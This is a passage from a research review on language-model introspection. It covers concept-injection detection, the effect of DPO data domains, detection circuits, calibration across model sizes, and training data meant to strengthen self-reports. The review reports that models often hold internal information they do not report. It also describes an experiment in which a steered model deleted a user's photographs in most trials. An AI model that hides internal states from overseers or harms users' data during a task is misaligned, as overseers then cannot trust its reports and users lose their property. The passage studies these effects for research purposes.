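| Math | +7.8 ± 2.4 | 1.6% | +12.7 ± 2.2 | 6.0% |
| Language-processing tasks | +6.5 ± 2.5 | 5.2% | +11.1 ± 2.3 | 5.6% |
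| Safety | +3.8 ± 2.7 | 6.0% | +11.5 ± 2.3 | 7.0% |

With all domains together, the score was +14.4 ± 1.6, and the model detected an injection and named the right concept in 7.0% of trials.

No domain was necessary. The model still discriminated whichever one the researchers left out, and the eight scores differ by no more than chance would produce. The paper's main text calls every domain sufficient, but the caption in its appendix says that none is. Both can be right, depending on what "sufficient" means. Seven of the eight domains each produced a score clearly above zero on its own, but only the multilingual data matched the full mixture.

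The ± figures for the right concept match one standard error for 500 trials. For math, √(0.016 × 0.984 / 500) is 0.6 points, the same as the published figure. If the figures for detection are also standard errors, a 95% interval is about twice as wide as the ± range in the table. The interval for safety would then run from about −1.5 to +9.1, so safety data alone may have had no effect beyond making the model answer "no" more often.

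Eight domains also give 28 pairs to compare, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance. Only the 11.1-point gap between multilingual and safety data remains significant after a standard correction for 28 comparisons. The gaps between dialogue-like data and math or code do not. The two halves of the table don't support a clear ranking either. General data had the second-highest score alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by only 1.3 points, less than leaving out safety data, which had the lowest score alone.

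Even the gap between multilingual and safety data may not come from the domain. The standard errors come from repeated trials, so they don't include variation between training runs of the same model. The appendix on these runs doesn't give the number of pairs in each, so some copies may have had more training than others. Changing β while holding the data fixed moved the score by 14.7 points, more than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring domains.

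The concept-naming results are stronger evidence of a domain effect. After DPO on math alone, the model named the right concept in 1.6% of trials, about the same as before any DPO. That rate is more than five standard errors below the full mixture's, and the rate for code alone is about three below. The math-only model did detect injections, though. Its detection rate must have been at least 7.8%, since the false-positive rate can't be negative, so it named the right concept in at most about a fifth of its detections. Perhaps math and code pairs give a model little practice in putting a vague topic into words. Adding them to other data did no visible harm, since leaving out math or code didn't raise the naming rate above 7.0%.

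Safety data had the opposite result. The copy trained on it named the right concept in 6.0% of trials, so it must have detected the injection in at least that many. Its score was only +3.8, so its false positive rate must have been at least 2.2%. False positives therefore explain at least part of the low score.

Even preference pairs about French or Python help a model detect changes to its activations. If Olmo 3.1's pairs resemble those of Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response usually comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. Weaker models make things up more often on every subject, so pairs from any domain could teach a model to stop claiming things it has no evidence for. This would explain the drop in false positives, but not by itself why the model still says "yes" when there is an injection. Preference pairs about whether a model has internal states can also change its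 detection rate, but none of these runs selected for them.

There is little other evidence on domains. A blog post by bamdad, *Same size, different mind*, compares two versions of Qwen2.5-32B at the same injection strength. The code model named the right concept in 2.3% of trials. The chat model never did, although it said "yes" in 47% of injection trials and in no control trials. The naming result appears to favor code, the reverse of Macar and colleagues' naming results. But 2.3% is a small rate, and the code model also had extra pretraining on code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of post-training data.

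### How the model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, using a tool that splits each layer's computation into many features. They found two kinds of feature that matter for detection.

Gate features, as the researchers call them, push the model toward answering "no". In ordinary text, these features are active around phrases such as "can't say no". They are most active when there is no injection, and injections suppress them. When the researchers kept the injection but reset the 200 most influential gates to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

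Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, suppress the gates. Each carrier responds to a change in a particular direction. For instance, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". Different concepts therefore activate different carriers, which all act on the same few gates. No small group of carriers is essential, but removing all the carriers for one gate roughly doubled its activity. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network.

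The main gate responds much less to injections in the base model, so post-training seems to have built this circuit or greatly strengthened it. A default "no" that evidence can override isn't specific to any subject, which fits the finding that training data from nearly any domain is enough. However, the domain experiments used Olmo, while the circuit was found in Gemma, and the researchers did not determine how preference training produces it.

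The circuit is also evidence against a general bias toward "yes". Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" did not change detection. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections, which could not happen if a single "yes" direction explained detection.

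### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that detects an injection may have no information about its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the injected concept, as they should have been if the model had partial information about the content.

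Their other experiments separate detection from naming more directly. In one, they replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok.", with the injected word ("Bread.") before asking the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct names also came later in a reply than wrong ones. These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual, and that the vector then pushes it toward the right word as it writes.

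Singh and colleagues extend the objection, finding that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. A model that reports both in the same way may be using a general anomaly detector, which would not meet their two conditions for introspection.

Evidence also suggests a bias toward "yes" that simple control questions miss. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Injections at one of the better layers led it to say it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It still reported its own injections more often at that layer, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real detection signal remains. *Introspection or entropy?* argues instead that open models' reports reflect how the injection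 distorts their output, and that the models aren't reading an internal state.

The best reply comes from an experiment in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during a fixed first exchange, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the concept only through its stored activations from that exchange. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

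They also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its preferred answer from a late layer. With the most favorable of 24 prompts, this method recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept they had injected. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

This shows that information about content can survive, which is hard to explain by noise alone. It doesn't refute Lederman and Mahowald's point that an earlier injection can make a word more likely without the model recognizing it as injected. The yes-or-no results also have a weakness, because answers to questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted toward "yes" too. They shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

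The content objection is less serious for the domain results, because the main score in those experiments counts only whether the model noticed an injection. However, the objection does mean that the score measures anomaly detection, and that a higher score is weak evidence that a model could describe what it is computing.

### Information that models don't report

A model's activations often contain information about an injection that its answers don't reflect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one, and asked the model which one it was. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe. Early in pretraining, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and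 the model 89.6%.

A base model from the same family as Olmo 3.1 can report something about its activations without any post-training. This limits what we can conclude from the DPO result. Choosing one of nine sentences only requires finding the most unusual one, whereas answering yes or no requires deciding whether anything is unusual enough to mention. Preference training may mainly teach the model to base its "yes" or "no" on information it already has.

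The location task is also easy for a classifier. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues used injections four times the size of typical activations. The base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6. Success at one layer and strength doesn't show that a model can inspect its computation in general.

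Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found a more worrying gap between the effects of an internal state and a model's report of it. Earlier researchers had identified a direction in open models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara also asked them after removing the added direction but keeping the altered text they had written, to test how much they could infer from the text alone.

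Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models almost never reported anything that couldn't be inferred from their altered text. Yet a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the state affected behavior. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% of trials with the sadness direction.

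The smaller models learned to report the state perfectly on new tasks after training on 80 tasks with labeled examples. But training on some states helped little with reporting others. Models labeled most new states as nothing or as a similar state from training. A developer who wants a model to report a particular state may therefore need training data about that state, even though general preference data helps with detecting anomalies.

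A model can also fail to report an injected concept because of the layer chosen for the injection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria in 400 injection trials, and suggests that Anthropic's post-training makes the difference. But Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected injections in 31.7% of coherent replies at layer 30. The failed replication used layers 70 to 100, and in Lederman and Mahowald's tests at layer 80, the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of replies. At that rate, 400 trials would give about three successes, so finding none isn't surprising. The replication also tested only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model.

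### From injected states to ordinary ones

Nobody injects vectors into a model in normal use, so the ability to detect one might be useless for anything else. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals that arise in their own computation, and found that the components that detect anomalies also produce these reports. If that holds more widely, preference data that improves anomaly detection could improve some ordinary self-reports too.

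In the same experiments, plain SFT on self-reports led to causal bypass, in which a model's reports are accurate on data similar to its training data but don't depend on the internal signal they describe. For example, if a signal is usually high when the input is about medicine, a model trained on correct reports of that signal can learn to answer "high" whenever it sees a medical question. Changing the signal during training, so that the correct report changed with it, reduced the problem.

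Adding more subjects to the data wouldn't reliably fix this, because each subject could bring its own shortcut. The training examples have to include cases where the internal state changes but the text doesn't, and ordinary math, code and dialogue data contain no such cases.

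## Does the effect of data domain depend on model size?

The domain comparison in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a single model with 32 billion parameters. The same data might affect a much smaller or larger model differently. That is a separate question from whether larger models know themselves better, because a large model could beat a small one while both respond to a data mixture in the same way. These AUROC values are invented to show the difference:

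| Invented numbers | Trained on math | Trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Large model | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The large model scores higher than the small one after either kind of training. Switching from math to dialogue adds 0.10 to the small model's score but only 0.02 to the large model's, so the effect of domain depends on size. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and here it equals 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. If the large model had scored 0.85 after dialogue, it would still score higher than the small one, but dialogue would add 0.10 at both sizes and the interaction would be zero.

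### Do larger models know themselves better?

Most studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues link larger model size to better self-monitoring. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from proprietary models whose size is secret.

For calibration, the answer depends on the measure. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well calibrated base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were on the meaning of their answers. When the models answered without reasoning, even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) similarly reports that, at a given level of confidence, models of different sizes were about equally likely to be right. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, however, found that calibration improved with size.

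Stated confidence can also seem to improve with model size when it has hardly changed. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), ECE fell as models got larger, but their median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00. Accuracy had risen toward that confidence, which lowers ECE without making the confidence more informative.

Larger models aren't reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones either. Sha and colleagues tested 17 models from five series in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*. Reasoning improved with size, but this ability didn't, and in some series the smallest models were best at it. Cacioli found a different trend in each of three families. The scores below are the share of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the share of right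 answers it withdrew, in percentage points:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B, 235B, 480B) | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The largest Qwen model is a coding model, so its low score could reflect its training data, its size or neither. The decline also disappears when scores are averaged over a wider set of five tasks, where the 480-billion-parameter model scored 31.2, slightly above the smallest model's 29.5. Each score in the table comes from one run on 90 questions.

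Models of the same size can differ just as much. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, on a measure of self-knowledge where 0 is chance. Before any special training, Qwen1.5 scored 0.21 and Qwen2.5 scored 0.90.

The evidence for improvement is stronger for the most capable models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, though post-training also affected the results. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models could use their own confidence strategically, without asking them to report it, and found increasingly strong evidence that they could in frontier models released since early 2024. Newer models differ from older ones in data and training methods as well as size, so neither result isolates the effect of size.

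Size can also matter more for some test subjects than others. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base models' uncertainty about the text they generate with their log loss on human text. The mismatch scaled roughly as model size to the power of −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for code, so a model ten times larger would have about 21% less mismatch on stories and 53% less on code. This result doesn't show what happens when researchers train models on different subjects.

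### Nine pretraining mixtures at two sizes

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on the same nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, with code making up 25% to 45%. They then used the same instruction dataset for SFT on all the models, so the experiment varies model size and pretraining data but not post-training data.

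For each of 20 benchmarks, the researchers averaged each model's confidence in its chosen answers. They then correlated average confidence before SFT with average confidence after it, across the nine mixtures. A correlation near 1 means the mixtures that produced the most confident models before SFT still did so afterward. They repeated this analysis for accuracy.

| Correlation between before and after SFT | 240M | 1B |
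|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all benchmarks | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Confidence, common sense | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Confidence, science | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy, all benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.59 |

In the larger models, pretraining data had a less lasting effect on confidence but a more lasting effect on accuracy. Fan, Paparas and colleagues conclude that SFT reorganizes confidence more in larger models. But the appendix lists ten passes through the SFT data for the larger models and five for the smaller ones, while the main text gives five for both. If the appendix is right, the larger models' confidence may have changed more because they were trained for more passes, although at half the learning rate.

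The researchers also checked whether models were more confident on the benchmarks where they scored higher. SFT hardly changed this correlation between accuracy and confidence, which was about 0.8 for science both before and after, and slightly negative for common sense.

One choice of data had opposite effects at the two sizes. FineWeb-Edu is web text strictly filtered for educational content, and RefinedWeb is filtered only lightly. These are the changes from using FineWeb-Edu in place of RefinedWeb, before SFT, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another:

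| | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Correlation between accuracy and confidence | −0.80 | +0.16 |

The very large apparent interaction in the second row rests on a correlation that compares whole benchmarks, not individual questions. A model that gave 0.9 to every question on an easy benchmark and 0.5 to every question on a hard one could get a perfect correlation without telling right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark. This category also has only four benchmarks, one with 56 questions, so the correlation can vary widely by chance.

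The RefinedWeb mixtures also took their code from a different collection than the FineWeb-Edu mixtures, so the web text wasn't the only difference. The reversal in accuracy is still a good reason not to choose a mixture by testing it on one small model, but it is much weaker evidence that the effect of data on self-knowledge depends on model size.

### The same reasoning traces in different models

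In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,480 math problems, with long, correct reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. The 14-billion-parameter model improved at math and at subjects outside its training data, such as coding and science. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less. The smallest model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including math, and kept writing very long responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker models copy the wordiness of reasoning without learning the useful parts, such as backtracking.

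They attribute the difference to capability, which depends on what a model learned in pretraining as well as its size. Results from a model of another family, InternLM2.5-20B, support this. The researchers also trained models on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024, math traces | AIME 2024, Countdown traces | GPQA, math traces | GPQA, Countdown traces |
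|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% → 47.7% | 12.0% → 26.0% | 39.7% → 48.5% | 39.7% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% → 66.0% | 14.7% → 41.7% | 44.1% → 63.3% | 44.1% → 53.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7% → 16.7% | 1.7% → 2.3% | 20.9% → 41.4% | 20.9% → 25.3% |

InternLM is the largest of the three models but gained the least on competition math. But math traces helped it slightly more than they helped Qwen3-14B on GPQA's graduate science questions. GPQA has four options per question, so InternLM's starting score of 20.9% was below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of its gain may come from learning to finish with a usable answer.

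These scores all measure problem-solving ability, and self-knowledge may not follow the same pattern. A habit of checking each step can help a model solve a coding problem even if it learned the habit from math. But to state a sensible confidence, it also needs an accurate estimate of how often its own checks catch its mistakes. Qwen3-32B's traces can't provide that estimate, because they reflect which problems are hard for Qwen3-32B. In Sha and colleagues' experiments, large models' traces made small models worse at judging their own answers, so training on traces could improve a model's ability while reducing its self-knowledge.

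Some evidence suggests that model size affects how well calibration training transfers. After Finlay and colleagues' calibration training on math, AUROC on graduate science questions rose by 0.105 in the 30-billion-parameter model and hardly at all in the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model also gained more on both sets of factual questions. But the two models started with quite different scores. The experiment also used only one training domain, so it can't show whether the effect of domain depends on size.

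### The sizes tested so far

The main comparisons of training domains used these models:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, Paparas and colleagues | Pretraining mixture | 240 million and 1 billion |
| Damani and colleagues | Calibration training on math or multi-step factual questions | 7 billion |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Calibration training on math or code | 8 billion |
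| Yax and colleagues | Subject of confidence training | Mostly 3 to 9 billion |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Domain of preference pairs | 32 billion |
| *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* | Subject of confidence training | Undisclosed (GPT-4.1-mini) |

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so the exact size difference between those models and the studied ones is unknown. The largest Qwen model in Cacioli's tests has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the largest model of known size in the table and 60 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. The amount of post-training differs even more. The preference-pair experiments used 5,000 examples, while Olmo 3 Think had more than 2 million in its SFT stage alone.

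### An experiment to measure the interaction

Researchers could run a factorial experiment, which would train every combination of base model and data domain. They could take the four Qwen3 base models that Ren and colleagues used and train separate copies of each on math, code and dialogue, for 12 combinations in total, with the same objective, number of examples and response length. Ren and colleagues have released their trained models, including checkpoints from partway through training, so researchers could measure the self-knowledge of the math-trained copies now.

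Each combination of data domain and model size needs several training runs, because an interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two domains. Measuring it requires comparing four averages instead of two, so the same precision takes twice as many runs per combination. If the interaction is half as large as the domain effect, detecting it equally reliably takes eight times as many runs per combination.

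The difficulty of the training problems could easily create a false interaction between domain and model size. A math set that is hard for a 1.7-billion-parameter model may be easy for a 14-billion-parameter one, and a model's overall confidence seems to reflect how often it was right during calibration training. Researchers could run the experiment once with the same problems for every model and once with problems chosen so that each model initially solves about half. If the interaction appears only with the shared problems, difficulty is the likely cause.

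Results also depend on the length of training. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, performance outside math often fell before it recovered, and smaller models recovered less. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence ranked answers after each pass through the SFT data. The score, which is at most 1, sometimes fell by up to 0.29 from one pass to the next. Researchers should therefore choose several checkpoints in advance and report them all.

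The test needs to include both questions that each model gets right and questions that it gets wrong, whatever the model's size. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 questions correctly, so it was impossible to test whether its confidence was lower when it was wrong. A large pool of questions, from very easy to very hard, would avoid this problem and let researchers compare models on subsets where their accuracy is similar.

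If a concept injection experiment uses the same prompt and layer for every model, a difference between sizes might only reflect how well that setup suits each model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that detection of injected concepts in their 32-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the prompt, and that the layers carrying the most information about the concept shifted with model depth.

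## Can developers strengthen or suppress self-monitoring through the data?

In most experiments so far, self-knowledge changed as a side effect of data that developers had chosen for other reasons. Several groups have now written training data specifically to change it, and as few as a thousand examples can have a clear effect. But it is often hard to tell whether the model got better at monitoring itself or only became more willing to report what it could already detect.

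### Ability and willingness

Suppose a model has an internal signal of how unusual its activations are, on a scale from 0 to 10. The signal never exceeds 3 without an injection and ranges from 2 to 9 with one. If the model reports an injection only when the signal passes 8, it will miss most of them. Training that lowers this threshold to 4 will raise the detection rate a lot without causing false positives, even though the signal is no more informative than before. So when false positives are near zero, even the detection rate minus the false positive rate can't separate the model's ability to detect injections from its willingness to report them. An AUROC computed from the probability of "yes" could, because it doesn't change when the threshold moves.

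There is good evidence that models don't always report information they have. When Macar and colleagues reset the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, its detection of injected thoughts fell by about three-quarters. They then started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and it still named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. Most of the information about the concept was therefore still available to the model, even though it would otherwise have answered "no".

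Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After an injection, the probability of "yes" that they read from layers 58 to 62 approached 100%, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The explanatory document made this model report injections, but it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Preference pairs about internal states

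Many chat models learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether this habit also stops them from reporting injections. The researchers took five finished chat models (Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-14B, Ministral-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and ran DPO on about 1,000 preference pairs at a time. For each model, they changed only the content of the pairs:

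| Pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm internal states | Claims emotions or experience in the first person | Denies them "as an LLM" | Better in four of the five models |
| Affirm a functional counterpart | Doesn't feel as humans do, but "something in me plays the same role" | Stresses that an AI is unlike a human | Better in all five |
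| Emotive style | Expresses surprise, awe or delight | Flat and competent | More detections, but far more false positives |
| Hedging | Says "I think" or "perhaps" | Firm, with equal shares of claims and denials | None |

A fifth set, ordinary preference pairs from Olmo's data, served as a control. The two affirming sets gave the most consistent gains and kept false positives near zero. Gemma and Qwen gained the most and Olmo the least. Only Ministral-8B didn't benefit from direct claims of internal states.

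The style sets help rule out the explanation that any talk of inner life makes a model more accurate. The emotive pairs included such talk, but they mainly taught the models to claim injections that weren't there. The hedging pairs varied only the certainty of the response, and this made no difference.

SFT on the same data didn't reproduce the gains from DPO. The models often claimed to detect injected thoughts indiscriminately. The earlier Olmo experiments showed the same contrast between DPO and SFT.

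The training included no injections, so the affirming pairs could hardly have taught the models what an injection is like. They more likely removed an obstacle to reporting one. Macar and colleagues also found that weakening Gemma's refusal behavior raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

The evidence on suppression is indirect because none of the five sets trained a model to prefer denial. The experiment shows that counteracting denial helps, but only suggests that more denial would hurt. Training a model to stop claiming feelings may therefore also make it worse at reporting real changes to its activations.

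However, the affirming pairs have a serious drawback, because they teach a model to make claims about itself that nobody has verified. They may also change more than how the model describes itself. Macar and colleagues liken the pairs to training data from Chua and colleagues, whose *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) examines preferences that emerge in models that claim to be conscious.

### Training on changed activations

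A developer can avoid these claims by training on questions whose correct answer depends on the model's activations. Macar and colleagues trained Gemma to name the injected concept when there was one and to deny an injection otherwise. They used 400 concepts and trained only one vector, which they added to the model's activations at one layer. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and false positives stayed at zero. They conclude that the vector mainly made Gemma more assertive about what it could already detect.

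Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, studied models so small that they might lack the ability to introspect. They first showed that yes-or-no questions can be useless for testing such models. In Llama-3.1-8B, injecting a thought raised the model's preference for "Yes" by the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese, and the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

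So they gave the models ten numbered sentences, injected a concept vector into the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. A general push toward "yes" can't help with this. Introspection fine-tuning is SFT on the correct sentence number. These are the accuracies, averaged over many injection layers and strengths, where chance is 10%:

| Llama model | Before training | After training with concept vectors | After training with random noise |
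|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

The smallest model started at chance and improved sixfold. Varying the injection layer during training was important, since training at one fixed layer brought the model only to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.1% to 46.7%.

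SFT worked here after failing with the affirming data, probably because the labels were different. In introspection fine-tuning, the correct answer changes with the injection even when the ten sentences stay the same, so the model has to use its activations to answer correctly. SFT on affirmations rewards the same claim whatever the model's internal state is.

Hahami and colleagues report that the skill generalized to a new task, in which the model had to pick the sentence with the stronger of two injections. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. At its best combination of layer and strengths it was right every time, so at others it must have chosen the weaker injection more often than the stronger one. The skill therefore transferred only in some settings. The introspection tests all used injected vectors,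 so they don't show whether the model became better at reporting states that arise naturally, such as uncertainty about an answer.

Ferrara's models also learned to report an injected pain direction from labeled examples whose text was identical in every condition, so they could learn the right label only from their activations. Without that training, the models rarely named the pain, even when the direction was still active while they answered (at most 1.9% of trials at the usual strength).

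Removing a model's trained denial of feelings didn't fix this. Earlier researchers had trained an adapter for that purpose. With the adapter, and under one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-7B reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including trials with no injection. Those reports never named pain. The adapter changed the model's answers but didn't make them more accurate.

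Training on a few labeled states can also create false reports. After Ferrara trained Qwen to name six states, including pain but not sadness, the model labeled sadness "pain" in every trial. Someone assessing the welfare of such a model could mistake this for evidence of pain, when the model had only used the closest label from its training.

### Comparing reasoning traces before task training

Developers who want a model to abstain more often usually add examples of abstention. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tried teaching models to recognize bad reasoning instead. In cognitive pairwise training (CPT), the model sees a math problem, its reference answer and two reasoning traces, and learns to write a short comparison and a verdict that one trace is better, both are good or both are bad.

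The traces came from Qwen3 models of three sizes. Some pairs contained a correct trace from a smaller model and an incorrect one from a larger model, so that always trusting the larger model wouldn't work. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least five judgments agreed. After CPT on 70,352 comparisons, the models went through ordinary SFT and RL on math.

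The table gives abstention scores on AbstentionBench, followed by average math accuracy. The abstention score is an F1 score out of 100 that combines how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions with how often its abstentions are justified. The 32-billion-parameter models were trained without RL.

| Model size | SFT on 9,484 math solutions | SFT on 79,836 math solutions | CPT, then SFT on 9,484 math solutions |
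|---|---|---|---|
| 32B (Olmo 3) | 64.9 / 68.9 | 62.2 / 70.7 | 66.0 / 69.1 |
| 14B (Qwen3) | 60.8 / 67.2 | 64.4 / 65.9 | 66.4 / 69.4 |
| 8B (Qwen3) | 61.7 / 58.4 | 66.3 / 60.0 | 66.8 / 60.6 |
| 4B (Qwen3) | 58.6 / 54.2 | 67.0 / 54.2 | 64.5 / 55.8 |
| 3B (Llama 3.2) | 45.4 / 21.6 | 57.4 / 29.9 | 56.5 / 21.8 |

At 14 billion parameters, CPT improved on the standard recipe by 5.6 points on abstention and 2.2 on math. The CPT model abstained on 51.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 45.2% for the standard model, and its abstentions were justified about as often. CPT also made abstention more stable. Math RL lowered F1 by 2.6 points in the standard 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.5 in the CPT version. At 3 billion parameters, the drops were 14.9 and 4.9 points.

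The middle column weakens the case for CPT in particular. Adding about 70,000 ordinary math solutions accounts for 3.6 of the 5.6 points at 14 billion parameters and 4.6 of the 5.1 at 8 billion. In the two smallest models, it led to better abstention than CPT. CPT did have the best math scores in all three Qwen sizes, so it's fair to conclude that it balanced the two abilities better in the larger models. This extra SFT on answerable math problems also improved abstention in four of the five models, which would be surprising if math as a subject taught models to guess.

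Li, Zhou and colleagues also compared CPT with direct training on abstention, in which about 23,000 of 80,000 SFT examples were unanswerable problems. Direct training gave a higher F1, but the 14-billion-parameter model then answered 76.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% after CPT.

It is not clear that CPT trains self-knowledge, because the model learns to judge other models' traces while it can see the answer. As in the earlier abstention tests, it could improve by reading more carefully, without learning anything about its own limits.

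### Widening the range of stated confidence

Calibration rewards such as RLCR score the confidence a model states, so they can only teach it about the values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems. They mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

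Their analysis shows why RL is slow to correct this. Let π be the model's probability of stating a particular confidence value, u the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where η is the value's raw score, or logit, before the model converts scores to probabilities. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question and can state either 0.9 or 0.3. Under a squared penalty, 0.9 earns −0.57 on average and 0.3 earns −0.21, so the model should switch to 0.3. If it states 0.3 half the time, the push toward 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.3 once in a thousand responses, the push is about 0.00036, or 250 times weaker.

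CalibSFT is a round of SFT before RL that gets the model to use the whole range. For each training problem, the researchers sample 50 responses. The target confidence for a response is

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong answers 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, so the model learns how hard the problem is while also learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

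Without rebalancing, 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers sample the same number of responses for each target value. They train the model's confidence on all responses but its reasoning only on correct ones, so that it learns to assign low confidence to its errors without learning to repeat them.

They trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on eight math datasets and eight others, most of them factual questions:

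| | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
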